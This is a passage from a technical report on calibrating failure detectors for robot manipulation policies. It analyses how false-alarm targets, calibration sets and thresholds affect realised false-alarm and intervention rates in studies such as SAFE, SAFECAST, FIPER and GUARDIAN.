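$$\frac{20}{39} \times \frac{19}{38} \times \frac{18}{37} \times \frac{17}{36} \approx 5.9\%.$$

The surgical experiments include such a case. For comparison, Huang and colleagues tried a simpler score, the error of the same network's image prediction. With the wrist camera, it raised false alarms in 4 of 20 successful tissue retractions, a rate of 20% against a target of 5%. They tested 14 calibrated combinations of score and camera on each of four tasks, and about three of those 56 results would be expected to have four or more false alarms even if the guarantee held. The 56 results contain 24 false alarms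 out of a possible 1,120, or 2.1%, so there is no sign that the method as a whole exceeds its target. However, the results all come from the same few rollouts, so they are not 56 independent tests.

Retraining the network also changes the false-alarm rate. Over four training runs with different random seeds, evaluated on the same test rollouts, FoMo-FD's rate with the wrist camera averaged 4.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. The 2.5% figure comes from one of those runs.

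### Four realised rates at a nominal 5%

In the RESCUE experiments, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues aimed for 5% false alarms on validation rollouts with every detector, including the SAFE-style one. The rollouts came from LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark with many variants of a few base tasks. The rates in the table are from held-out rollouts.

| Detector | Policy | Realised rate | Held-out rollouts |
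|---|---|---|---|
| Steps since progress | OpenVLA-OFT | 7.25% | New rollouts, base tasks not held out |
| Steps since progress | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 7.04% | New rollouts, base tasks not held out |
| Sampling disagreement | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 2.3% | New rollouts, base tasks not held out |
| SAFE-style network | OpenVLA-OFT | 26.5%, mean of three training runs | Rollouts of held-out base tasks |

Steps since progress is the stalled-gripper score described in the first section. Sampling disagreement measures how much eight actions differ when the policy, here the VLA model $\pi_{0.5}$, generates them for the same situation.

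The two rates near 7% are not strong evidence of a fault. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 415 of its 481 LIBERO-Plus rollouts. Even if all 415 had been test rollouts, the Wilson interval around 7.25% would run from 5.1% to 10.2%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 481 variants come from only ten base tasks, and rollouts of the same task tend to be similar. The score is also a whole number, so moving the threshold by one can make the false-alarm rate jump, and there may be no threshold that gives exactly 5%.

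Sampling disagreement had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, below the 5% target, so a lower threshold might have caught more failures without exceeding the target.

Chance is a poor explanation for the 26.5% false-alarm rate. Even with only 19 calibration rollouts, about 0.3% of calibration sets would give a true rate that high, and the 26.5% is an average over three runs. The change of tasks is a more likely cause, because the SAFE-style network may generally give successful rollouts higher scores on unfamiliar tasks. The other detectors weren't tested on new tasks, so their lower rates don't show that they would do better there. The comparison also doesn't prove that the change of tasks caused the higher rate, since the SAFE-style detector is the only one of the four that needed training on labelled rollouts.

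### Uncorrected quantiles

A threshold can also be too low because of how the engineer computed it. In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) detect failures by tracking objects and comparing their movements and relative positions with those in demonstrations. They set a time-varying band with the ordinary quantile, without the "+1" in the rank. They acknowledge that with a few tens of calibration demonstrations, the difference is not negligible and the nominal level is only a rough guide.

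With 30 demonstrations and a 5% target, for instance, the ordinary quantile is the 29th smallest value and the corrected one is the 30th. The ordinary quantile gives an average false-alarm rate of 6.5% and an 18.4% chance that the true rate is above 10%. The corrected quantile lowers these to 3.2% and 4.2%.

If the engineer rounds the rank up, leaving out the correction raises the average false-alarm rate above the target by at most $(1-\alpha)/(n+1)$. For a 5% target, that is 3.1 percentage points with 30 rollouts and just under one point with 99. With 30 rollouts, a missing correction could therefore explain an average rate of 7%, but not one of 26%.

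### Reused training data

No such limit applies when the detector was also trained on the calibration rollouts. A network usually has lower error on its training data than on new data, so if the failure score measures that error, the reused rollouts score too low and the threshold is set too low. The corrected rank doesn't fix this, because the maximum scores of the calibration rollouts no longer come from the same distribution as those of new rollouts.

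Römer and colleagues reused rollouts in this way for FIPER's novelty score. Used alone with a constant threshold, at nominal rates between 1% and 10%, the score raised false alarms in 58% to 74% of successful rollouts in the three simulated tasks and in 33% and 39% in the two real ones. They also trained logpZO, another detector that learns what normal observations look like, on the same reused rollouts, but its false-alarm rates on the five tasks ranged from 7% to 24%. It is unclear from these results how much of the excess came from reuse, because the two detectors also differed in how many recent scores they added up, and many test scenes had been altered. Calibrating the same trained network on fresh rollouts would separate the effect of reuse.

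### Changed conditions

The altered scenes are a separate problem. Römer and colleagues calibrated on rollouts under normal conditions but wanted to see whether FIPER could tell real failures from harmless changes. In 300 of the 400 test rollouts of the sorting task, they changed the size of the blocks or moved the target boxes. They also made changes in 600 of the 800 stacking rollouts and in all rollouts of both real tasks. Any alarm in a rollout that succeeds despite the change counts as false.

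The bound doesn't cover altered scenes, so a realised false-alarm rate far above the nominal one doesn't contradict the theory, but the operator still has to handle the extra alarms. It helps to report false alarms separately for normal and altered conditions. If the rate is near its target in normal conditions and high in altered ones, the calculation is probably sound and the calibration set is too narrow for the job.

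More rollouts from the old conditions can't solve this problem, because they only reduce random error in estimating a threshold that is wrong for the new conditions.

### Per check or per rollout

Some nominal and realised false-alarm rates differ only because one is measured per check and the other per rollout. With 30 independent checks, a false-alarm rate of 1% per check becomes 26% per rollout, and a target of 5% per rollout allows only about 0.17% per check. Consecutive scores are rarely independent, because a high score is often followed by another high score. Depending on how strongly the checks are related, 1% per check can mean anything from 1% to 30% per rollout, so finding the per-rollout rate requires counting the rollouts that have a false alarm.

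FIPER compares three kinds of threshold on the same rollouts and at the same nominal rates. The false-alarm rate was 35% with the per-step threshold, 13% with the constant conformal threshold and, as noted above, 16% with the conformal band. The altered scenes affected all three, so most of the gap between 35% and the other two rates comes from how the thresholds were set.

The opposite confusion can also occur. Rolland and colleagues set their nominal level per rollout but measured false alarms per time step. At a nominal 5%, their detectors flagged 0.2 to 3% of normal steps, and at a nominal 99%, they flagged 10 to 15%. These figures can't establish that the realised rates differ from the nominal level, although Rolland and colleagues conclude that they do. A nominal 99% allows an alarm at some point in nearly every normal rollout, and if those alarms are brief, they could easily add up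 to only 10 or 15% of the steps.

Their table-setting test has 21 episodes with about 10,500 normal frames, recorded at 15 frames per second. If the detector flags 1% of these frames, or about 105, they could form one seven-second alarm in a single episode or an alarm of a third of a second in each of the 21. If every alarm stops the robot, the same 1% rate could mean one interruption or 21.

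## What should a calibration set contain?

A conformal threshold limits false alarms only on rollouts that are exchangeable with those in the calibration set. The calibration rollouts therefore determine the robot, tasks and scenes for which the limit holds. Calibrating on a wider range of conditions takes more robot time and can make the detector less sensitive.

### Successes only, or failures too?

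Failed rollouts don't affect a threshold set for a false-alarm target, even if the detector was trained on them. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained the detector in *SAFE* on both successful and failed rollouts but calibrated its time-varying band on successes.

A calibration set without failures is easier and safer to collect, but an engineer needs some failures to measure the detection rate. Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks on a real robot arm. Equal numbers let an engineer measure the false-alarm and missed-failure rates about equally well, but the sample no longer shows how often the policy fails. Anyone who collects rollouts this way should also record how many attempts it took, because a threshold's expected loss depends on that rate.

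### Policy rollouts or recorded demonstrations?

Demonstrations usually exist before the policy does. An engineer can feed the recorded images to the policy and compute many failure scores without moving the robot, so no equipment is at risk. However, a person usually controlled the robot in those recordings, so the movements and pace are that person's, not the policy's. The policy has often learned from the same recordings, which can make the threshold too low, as with FIPER's reused rollouts.

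*RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's training data to calibrate a monitor that makes small corrections. At each decision, the policy generates two action sequences from different random noise, and the failure score measures how much they disagree. The threshold is the 95th percentile of this score on the training data, and two scores in a row above it trigger a correction. For a policy called QwenPI, Chen and colleagues report that the scores have a similar distribution for five training trajectories, 100 or the full set, and conclude that a small subset is enough.

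This is consistent with the rule that a 5% target needs at least 19 successful rollouts, because the two thresholds have different aims. Chen and colleagues limit the share of decisions above the threshold, not the share of rollouts with an alarm, and one trajectory contains many decisions. Five trajectories give only five maxima, which can't support a per-rollout target below 1/6, or 17%. Decisions within a trajectory also tend to be alike, so five trajectories contain less information than the number of decisions suggests. Two distributions can also look similar overall but differ in the top few percent, where the threshold lies.

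Across seven kinds of change to the scene or instruction in LIBERO-Plus, the trigger fired in 9 to 43% of successful rollouts and 78 to 100% of failed ones. These changes probably account for some of the false alarms. A high false-alarm rate may be acceptable for RESETTLE, because the robot makes one corrective movement and then returns to its policy. A rate of 43% would be hard to accept in a monitor that stops the robot or calls a person. Five trajectories may therefore be enough to set a rough threshold when false alarms do little harm, but they aren't enough to hold the false-alarm rate per rollout to a low limit.

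Calibration rollouts should also come from the version of the policy that will run. This matters most for detectors that read the policy's internal activations. Gu and colleagues had two versions of the same model, trained for different robots, and fitted a separate detector to each because the two versions had different internal features. Chen and colleagues used the same recovery module for several policies but calibrated a separate threshold for each policy.

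### Familiar tasks or new ones?

Users can give a VLA model tasks that nobody has tried before, so engineers cannot calibrate on all of them. The SAFE experiments tested detectors calibrated only on familiar tasks. One of their benchmarks, LIBERO-10, has ten simulated tasks, and Gu and colleagues ran each 50 times. They set aside three random tasks as unseen and trained the detector on 60% of the 350 rollouts from the other seven. They used the successful rollouts among the remaining 140 to set the band, then applied it to the unseen tasks.

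Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption behind the guarantee may not hold in this test. In their plots for one random seed, SAFE's false-alarm rate stayed close to the target on two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three, including the real robot. They had also used the 140 rollouts to choose settings such as the learning rate, so the score was not fixed before calibration, although the proof requires it to be. The change of tasks probably matters more than this reuse, but the results don't separate the two effects.

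A new threshold can't recover all of the performance a monitor loses on unseen tasks. On the real robot, the AUROC of one version of SAFE fell from 0.87 on familiar tasks to 0.64 on unseen ones, so the score itself was much worse at telling failures from successes.

In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) also tested their detector on unseen tasks. It learns to find the most suspicious moments of a failed rollout from a label that marks only the whole rollout as failed. They set its band on held-out successes and averaged the results over false-alarm targets of 15, 20 and 25%. The table gives balanced accuracy, which weights both kinds of error equally.

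| Test | Hide-and-Seek, familiar tasks | Hide-and-Seek, unseen tasks | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, OpenVLA | 0.852 | 0.834 | 0.823 | 0.775 |
| LIBERO-10, $\pi_0$ | 0.885 | 0.892 | 0.870 | 0.801 |
| VLABench (simulated), $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.856 | 0.713 | 0.788 | 0.641 |
| Real arm, cubes, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.966 | 0.914 | 0.992 | 0.797 |
| Real arm, kitchen, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.968 | 0.972 | 0.784 | 0.878 |

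Hide-and-Seek lost little balanced accuracy on unseen tasks, except on VLABench. But balanced accuracy doesn't show whether the false-alarm target was met. A score of 0.713 could mean 20% false alarms and 63% detection, or 40% false alarms and 83% detection. If the calibration rollouts came from seen tasks, as in SAFE, the false-alarm bound doesn't cover unseen tasks, however high the accuracy is.

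Gu and colleagues picked the unseen tasks at random, so these should be no harder on average than the familiar ones, but the detector had already learned from other rollouts of the familiar tasks. An engineer can remove this difference, and so extend the bound to new tasks, by dividing the tasks into three groups, one each for training, calibrating and testing the detector. The calibration and test tasks are then equally new to the detector.

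A calibration set needs many tasks to support a target on new tasks. If future tasks come from the same population as the calibration tasks, a rollout of a new task is exchangeable with a set made up of one rollout from each calibration task. Under the strict ranking argument, the lowest target the set can support therefore depends on the number of tasks. With seven tasks, the lowest target is 1/8, or 12.5%, and a 5% target needs 19 tasks. More rollouts of the same seven tasks don't lower the 12.5% limit.

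### One threshold for all tasks, or one for each?

A pooled threshold needs far fewer rollouts than a separate threshold for each task. With ten tasks and a 5% target, it needs at least 19 successful rollouts instead of at least 190. Pooling is also the only option for a task without calibration data. SAFE uses a pooled band, and Chen and colleagues used one threshold for all the tasks in a benchmark.

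However, a pooled threshold limits only the average false-alarm rate across tasks. Suppose one of ten equally common tasks involves a delicate insertion, which gives high scores even when it goes well. The detector could interrupt half of the good insertions and no other good rollouts, for an overall false-alarm rate of 5%.

When tasks differ in length, a pooled time-varying band can also have very little data for the later steps. In the real-robot experiments of Gu and colleagues, the 13 tasks ran for between 200 and 500 steps, and only three were still running at step 450.

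If there are too few successes to set a separate threshold for each task, an engineer can group tasks with similar lengths and typical scores. The engineer should choose the groups using data outside the calibration set, such as the detector's training rollouts, because grouping tasks by their calibration scores would undermine the guarantee.

### Clean scenes or expected disturbances?

Calibrating in tidy, well-lit scenes keeps the threshold low and the detector sensitive, but successful rollouts in cluttered scenes may then set off alarms. Adding successful rollouts from cluttered scenes to the calibration set raises the threshold, which reduces false alarms but may cause the detector to miss failures.

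In an invented example, a calibration set contains 99 successful rollouts from clean scenes. The 5% threshold is the 95th of their peak scores, ranked from lowest to highest, which is 6. The engineer then replaces 20 of these rollouts with successes from cluttered scenes, whose peak scores are spread evenly from 7 to 10. The remaining clean rollouts all peak below 7, so the threshold rises to about 9.4. Every success in clutter set off an alarm at the old threshold, and about a fifth do at the new one. But a failure in a clean scene that peaks at 8 no longer sets off an alarm.

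The proportions of each condition also matter. If the set matches the mix of conditions in use, the 5% limit applies to the mix as a whole. With 80% of successes from clean scenes and 20% from clutter, false-alarm rates of 1% and 21% would meet the limit. An engineer who collects a fixed number of successes in each condition can easily get the mix wrong. If half of all rollouts are in clutter, and the policy succeeds in 90% of the clean ones and 50% of the cluttered ones, clutter accounts for only 36% of successes. Running the expected mix and keeping every success is simpler.

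### What SAFECAST tested

Starting from SAFE's design, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested in *SAFECAST* how much it helps to include disturbances. They changed the scene or the instruction and ran the policy again, and they call the resulting rollouts contrast sets. Editing the images of an old rollout would have taken less work, but it would have kept the actions the robot chose in the original scene.

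In simulation, they added distracting objects or had a language model write three paraphrases of each instruction. On a real Franka arm, they also used cluttered backgrounds, new objects and instructions with negations, and some rollouts combined visual and language changes. The tests involved stronger shifts. The simulated test used 2,406 LIBERO-Plus rollouts, and the real one had new tasks and objects, clutter, and different lighting and starting positions.

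Rajaprakash and colleagues compared four configurations: ordinary rollouts for both training and calibrating the detector (SAFE), perturbed rollouts added only to training, perturbed rollouts added only to calibration, and perturbed rollouts added to both (SAFECAST). The policy itself stayed the same. The calibration sets contained these rollouts:

| Setting | Ordinary successes | Ordinary failures | Perturbed successes | Perturbed failures |
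|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, $\pi_0$ | 45 | 5 | 53 | 37 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 42 | 8 | 23 | 94 |
| Real arm, $\pi_0$ | 14 | 28 | 9 | 21 |
| Real arm, $\pi_0$-FAST | 19 | 19 | 12 | 20 |

Only the successes determine the band, so the 117 perturbed OpenVLA rollouts added just 23 useful ones. When a policy copes badly with disturbances, it can take many rollouts to collect a few successes. The perturbed rollouts also made the calibration sets larger. With $\pi_0$ on the real arm, the number of successes rose from 14 to 23, which lowers the smallest possible target from 6.7% to 4.2%. Some of the effect of adding perturbed rollouts may therefore come from the larger number of successes rather than from the perturbations.

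The main results are F1 scores, averaged over nine false-alarm targets from 10% to 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision (the share of alarms that are correct).

| Setting | Always predict failure | SAFE | Perturbed training | Perturbed calibration | Both (SAFECAST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, $\pi_0$ | 0.527 | 0.713 | 0.752 | 0.737 | 0.753 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.831 | 0.859 | 0.869 | 0.863 | 0.873 |
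| Real arm, $\pi_0$ | 0.732 | 0.409 | 0.584 | 0.448 | 0.541 |
| Real arm, $\pi_0$-FAST | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.805 |

SAFECAST beats SAFE in all four settings. But with $\pi_0$ on the real arm, always predicting failure scores 0.73, while SAFE scores 0.41 and SAFECAST scores 0.54. All four configurations score below 0.73 at every one of the 15 targets that Rajaprakash and colleagues list, with a maximum of 0.665. On both real-robot policies, perturbed training alone does slightly better than SAFECAST.

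A monitor that always predicts failure would be useless, because it would interrupt every good rollout. It gets a high F1 because F1 gives no credit for leaving good rollouts alone and because most test rollouts failed (about 58%, judging by the 0.732). Even so, the low scores of SAFE and SAFECAST show that both missed most failures. At a 5% target, SAFE's F1 on the real arm with $\pi_0$ was 0.153. With 58% failures, that means it detected roughly 8 to 14% of them, whatever its false-alarm rate. SAFECAST's F1 of 0.244 corresponds to 14 to 24%.

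### An unusual ROC-AUC

Rajaprakash and colleagues also report a "ROC-AUC", which is not the AUROC defined earlier. They calculate the false-alarm and detection rates at each target and take the area under the resulting points. Their headline values closely match the area between the points for the 10% and 90% targets. For SAFE with $\pi_0$ in simulation, for example, the accumulated area is 0.116 at the 10% target and 0.440 at the 90% target. The difference is 0.324, close to the headline value of 0.327.

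An area below 0.5 doesn't mean the detector is worse than chance, because part of the curve is missing. A perfect detector whose false-alarm rate ran from 0 to 25% over the targets would get 0.25, while random guessing with a rate from 0 to 80% would get 0.32. A detector that always predicts failure produces a single point, so its area is 0.

Adding perturbed rollouts only to the calibration set raised the value for $\pi_0$ in simulation from 0.327 to 0.438. This doesn't change the failure score, so most of the gain probably comes from a wider range of false-alarm rates. The paper's significance tests use this measure, so they don't establish that SAFECAST ranks failures better.

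### Did perturbed data restore the target?

For the simulated results with $\pi_0$, the F1 scores give approximate false-alarm rates, because Rajaprakash and colleagues report that the detectors caught nearly all failures at every target, and 35.7% of the test rollouts failed. At a 5% target, SAFE's rate was about 20% and SAFECAST's about 10%. At a 10% target, the rates were about 27% and 13%. The perturbed data therefore removed much of the excess over the target, but not all. Rajaprakash and colleagues write that their method does not restore exchangeability and may do worse under disturbances it hasn't covered.

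The results at a 5% target also fit the trade-off between false alarms and missed failures:

| F1 at a 5% target | SAFE | Perturbed training | Perturbed calibration | Both (SAFECAST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, $\pi_0$ | 0.845 | 0.890 | 0.841 | 0.914 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.856 | 0.929 | 0.809 | 0.863 |
| Real arm, $\pi_0$ | 0.153 | 0.413 | 0.128 | 0.244 |
| Real arm, $\pi_0$-FAST | 0.594 | 0.731 | 0.581 | 0.641 |

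Perturbed calibration alone lowered F1 in all four settings, though only slightly in some, probably because difficult successes raised the threshold and the detector missed more failures. Perturbed training alone raised F1 in all four. Training can teach the network to stop giving high scores to good rollouts in clutter, whereas calibration can only move the threshold. An engineer who can retrain the detector should therefore add disturbances to its training data before relying on a higher threshold.

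More kinds of disturbance didn't always help. Rajaprakash and colleagues tried further sets with changes in lighting, table texture and sentence structure. Pooling them generally gave worse results than using the original distracting objects and paraphrases. The team kept the number of training steps fixed, so the network had less practice with each kind of change.

Simulation data can replace some real rollouts. In another test on the real arm, Rajaprakash and colleagues trained the detector in simulation and calibrated it on real perturbed rollouts. Its average F1 was 0.523, compared with 0.478 for a detector trained and calibrated only on the smaller set of real data.

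### When to recalibrate

Even a well-chosen calibration set goes out of date. Worn gripper pads let objects slip more often, so good rollouts include more second attempts and score higher. A camera that shifts by a few millimetres changes every image. Either can raise the false-alarm rate even if the software stays the same. Drift can also lower scores, so the detector misses more failures, which may go unnoticed because there are fewer alarms.

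After a policy update, the robot may move faster or hesitate at different points, and the network may represent the same scene differently. The threshold then needs to be recalibrated on new rollouts, and a detector that reads internal activations may need retraining. Changing the number of actions per chunk or how the policy samples its actions can have similar effects. The SAFECAST experiments kept each policy fixed, so they do not show how much a typical update shifts the threshold.

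If every alarm stops the robot, recalibrating on successful rollouts from normal operation lowers the threshold each time, because only rollouts that stayed below the previous threshold could finish. With a 5% target, each round cuts off roughly another 5% of the remaining good rollouts. After ten calibrations, the detector would interrupt about 40% ($1 - 0.95^{10}$) of the rollouts that would have succeeded, even if the robot hadn't changed.

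To avoid this, the engineer can have the software log alarms without acting on them in a random share of rollouts, with a person on hand if a failure could do damage. The engineer can also use these rollouts to check the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 5%, ten or more alarms in 100 successful rollouts occur only about 3% of the time, so such a count is a good reason to investigate.

Before recalibrating in response to rising scores, the engineer should check whether the policy's success rate has fallen. If scores are rising because the gripper is wearing out, a higher threshold silences the alarms without fixing the fault.

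### A recipe

1. List the tasks, scenes and disturbances the robot will meet, with a rough share for each. This follows from the exchangeability assumption. The SAFE results on unseen tasks show how the target can fail when calibration and use differ.

2. Use separate rollouts to train, calibrate and test the detector. If the robot will receive new tasks, separate the tasks as well. The proof requires a score that is fixed before calibration, but the split into three groups of tasks has no experimental support here.

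3. Run the policy version that will be deployed, in the expected mix of conditions, and keep every success. A 5% target needs at least 19 successes, or 59 for 95% confidence in the particular threshold. These numbers come from the mathematics. Five trajectories are enough only for a rough threshold, and the evidence for that comes from one policy and a limit per decision.

4. Add the most likely disturbances to the detector's training data first, and then to the calibration set. SAFECAST supports the first part in all four settings. Adding disturbances to calibration as well had mixed results at a 5% target, so compare missed failures before and after.

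5. Keep the labelled failures to measure the detection rate. In the SAFECAST tests at a 5% target, the detectors missed most failures of $\pi_0$ on the real arm, which a calibration set of successes alone would not have revealed.

6. Set a threshold for each task that has enough successes, pool the rest, and check the false-alarm rate of every pooled task. The reason is arithmetic, since none of the experiments above compares pooled and separate thresholds directly.

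7. Recalibrate after any change to the policy, cameras or gripper, and whenever the rollouts with logged but inactive alarms show too many false ones. This is engineering judgement, and how often it is necessary will depend on the robot.

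## How much do intervention results change when the threshold changes?

Recalibrating a detector changes its threshold, which changes the intervention rate even if the robot performs the same. How much the rate changes depends on how often the policy fails and how well the detector separates failures from successes.

### One policy at three thresholds

Let $A$ be the share of rollouts with at least one alarm. Every such rollout would have either failed or succeeded without help, so

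$$A(\eta) = p\,D(\eta) + (1-p)\,F(\eta),$$

where $p$ is the failure prevalence, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate at threshold $\eta$. If every alarm leads to an intervention, $A$ is also the share of rollouts with an intervention.

A hypothetical policy fails in 10% of rollouts, so out of 1,000 rollouts, 100 would fail and 900 would succeed. The table shows the results at three thresholds of the same detector.

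| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | All alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 30% | 95 | 270 | 365 | 74% |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 80 | 90 | 170 | 53% |
| High | 50% | 2% | 50 | 18 | 68 | 26% |

The intervention rate is 36.5% at the low threshold and 6.8% at the high one, a factor of more than five, even though the robot is unchanged. The detector isn't a poor one, since these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.93 if the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width.

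### Why good policies get mostly false alarms

We now keep the middle threshold and let the policy improve. We assume the detection and false-alarm rates stay at 80% and 10%, although in practice a new policy may also produce different scores.

| Failure prevalence | Correct alarms per 1,000 rollouts | False alarms per 1,000 rollouts | Intervention rate | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
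| 40% | 320 | 60 | 38.0% | 16% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 17.0% | 53% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 11.4% | 86% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 10.7% | 93% |

When the failure rate falls from 10% to 1%, the intervention rate falls only from 17.0% to 10.7%. It can't drop below 10% at this threshold, because even a policy that never failed would set off false alarms in 10% of its rollouts. For a very reliable policy, the intervention rate is only slightly above the detector's false-alarm rate.

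At most half of the alarms are false if

$$F \le \frac{p\,D}{1-p}.$$

If a policy fails in 1% of rollouts and the monitor detects 80% of those failures, the false-alarm rate must be 0.81% or less for at least half of the alarms to be correct. A conformal threshold with that target needs at least 123 successful calibration rollouts. Raising the threshold that far would probably reduce the detection rate, so the false-alarm rate would have to be even lower. With a policy that failed 43% of the time, only 3 of SentryVLA's 159 alarms were false. With a policy that failed 1% of the time, about 59% of its alarms would be false at the same threshold, if its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

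### Six alarm rules for the same two scores

FIPER combines a score for unfamiliar observations with one for uncertain actions. Römer and colleagues compared three kinds of threshold on these scores. For each kind, they tried raising an alarm only when both scores crossed their thresholds, and raising one when either score did. They averaged the results over nominal false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%. The last two columns below show the result of applying the identity to a hypothetical policy that fails 10% of the time.

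| Warnings required | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Intervention rate at 10% failures | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Constant conformal | 59% | 13% | 18% | 66% |
| Both | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 22% | 67% |
| Both | Per-step | 91% | 35% | 41% | 78% |
| Either | Constant conformal | 93% | 57% | 61% | 85% |
| Either | Conformal band | 98% | 82% | 84% | 88% |
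| Either | Per-step | 100% | 95% | 96% | 90% |

With the same policy and the same two scores, the intervention rate could range from 18% to 96%, depending on the rule. All six rules have the same nominal targets, so "calibrated at 1 to 10%" doesn't distinguish them. The false-alarm rates include the altered test scenes. The rules may also differ in how many recent scores they add up, since Römer and colleagues tuned that number separately for each method.

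The per-step threshold also triggers the alarm earlier. When both warnings are required, it detects failures on average after 30% of the maximum rollout length, compared with 47% for the band. If a person took over at each alarm and kept control until the time limit, then in 1,000 rollouts with 100 failures, the detected failures alone would take as much human time as 64 full-length rollouts with the per-step threshold and 38 with the band. Lowering a threshold can therefore increase the time under intervention both by adding alarms and by triggering them earlier.

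Two thresholds can have the same balanced accuracy but different intervention rates. When both warnings are required, the band and the per-step threshold each have a balanced accuracy of 0.78, but at a 10% failure rate, the intervention rate is 22% with the band and 41% with the per-step threshold. If the detection and false-alarm rates rise by the same amount, the intervention rate also rises by that amount, while balanced accuracy stays the same.

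Römer and colleagues varied the nominal target while keeping the kind of threshold fixed. A stricter target reduced both false alarms and detected failures, so accuracy changed little. They concluded that no target is best in general and averaged their results over ten targets. Averaging is a fair way to compare detectors, but a robot in use has only one threshold, and its intervention rate may be far from the average.

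### Ten confidence thresholds for brain signals

GUARDIAN is a monitor for robots that people control with brain signals. A decoder uses electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) to predict which of four movements the person is imagining. Each movement stands for a command, such as grasp or release. When the monitor flags a prediction as unreliable, the robot halts.

In *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics*, Kim and Parker Jones (2025) tested a robot monitor on EEG recordings from nine people. In one experiment, they tried ten confidence thresholds for each of four decoders. The robot halts when confidence is below the threshold, so a higher threshold means more interventions. The table shows the results for two of the decoders.

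| Confidence threshold | EEGNet: trials halted | EEGNet: "safety rate" | RealIntent: trials halted | RealIntent: "safety rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 44.4% | 0% | 29.2% |
| 0.5 | 23.4% | 46.7% | 27.3% | 49.8% |
| 0.7 | 54.2% | 52.3% | 61.2% | 64.7% |
| 0.9 | 82.3% | 56.7% | 86.6% | 70.3% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 56.7% | 100% | 70.3% |

The safety rate is the share of trials in which the monitor either halts the robot when the decoder is wrong or lets it move when the decoder is right. Both decoders are wrong more often than right, so a monitor that always halts the robot gets the highest safety rate in the table.

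Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 with EEGNet halts another 59% of trials and raises the safety rate by 10 percentage points. Each extra halt raises the rate if the decoder was wrong and lowers it if the decoder was right, so the decoder was wrong in about 58% of the extra halts. EEGNet is wrong in 54% of all trials, so halting trials at random would have worked nearly as well. The other three decoders were wrong in 64 to 70% of the extra halts and are wrong in 70 to 73% of all trials. Between 0.5 and 0.9, the threshold mainly controls how often the robot halts and does little to pick out the trials where the decoder is wrong.

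These calculations are rough because the published figures are slightly inconsistent. The safety rate with no halts is the share of trials where the decoder is right, and the safety rate with a halt in every trial is the share where it is wrong. The two should add up to 100%, but their sum ranges from 94.4% to 101.1%, depending on the decoder.

The best threshold also depends on how the engineer weighs safety against letting the robot act. Kim and Parker Jones found that 0.90 was best when only the safety rate counted, and the monitor then halted 85% of trials. When they gave most weight to letting the robot act, the best threshold was 0.40, and the monitor halted 15% of trials.

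The 94 to 97% safety rates they highlight come from the full monitor, which also checks for muscle activity in the signal, rapid changes of intent and faults in the robot's plan. It halted 52 to 71% of trials. They don't report how these results depend on the added checks' thresholds.

### Changing only the decision rule

The FIPER and GUARDIAN results come from recorded data. A recording can show when the first alarm would have occurred at any threshold, but not what would have happened after an intervention. Measuring the success rate under intervention requires new rollouts for each rule.

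*Before We Act* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with CARE, a method for teams of robots. Each robot has a planned action and five alternatives, such as waiting, slowing down or moving back. A network estimates how much each alternative would help the team, taking into account how the other robots would react. If the estimate is high enough, the robot overrides its plan. No person is involved, but the override is triggered in the same way as an alarm.

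Li and colleagues kept the trained network fixed and ran 120 simulated rollouts with each decision rule.

| Rule for overriding the plan | Steps with an override | Successful rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Never override | 0% | 97 of 120 (80.8%) |
| Use the average estimated benefit | 98% | 51 of 120 (42.5%) |
| Use a cautious estimate, without calibration | 38% | 94 of 120 (78.3%) |
| Calibrate the cautious estimate for each alternative separately | 18% | 107 of 120 (89.2%) |
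| Calibrate it for all alternatives together | 6% | 103 of 120 (85.8%) |

The cautious estimate is a value that the true benefit should exceed 95% of the time. To calibrate it for all alternatives together, Li and colleagues used 24 simulated situations. In each, they found the largest amount by which the estimate exceeded the actual benefit of any alternative. They then subtracted the 23rd smallest of these 24 errors from every new estimate. This is the ranked conformal rule with a 10% target, since (24 + 1) × 0.9 rounds up to 23.

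Subtracting the same number from every estimate raises the evidence needed for an override, just as a higher threshold would, without changing which alternative looks best. This subtraction alone cut overrides from 38% to 6% of steps, while successes rose from 94 to 103.

The two calibrated rules differ by only four successes, and their 95% Wilson intervals overlap widely (82 to 94% and 78 to 91%). Yet one overrides the plan three times as often as the other. An experiment may therefore be too small to show a difference in success between rules that intervene at very different rates. The test also doesn't show that fewer overrides are always better, because the rule with no overrides had fewer successes than either calibrated rule, and whether an intervention helps depends on more than the threshold.

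### Stable rankings and unstable rates

If detector A catches more failures than detector B at every false-alarm rate, the choice of a shared false-alarm target affects how many alarms occur, but not which detector is better.

*EQC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for such a stable ranking. Its policy, EqC, starts each action as random noise and improves it in small steps toward higher values of a learned function called an energy. In demonstrations, the energy rises predictably between the noise and the final action. The failure score measures how far the actual rise departs from that pattern.

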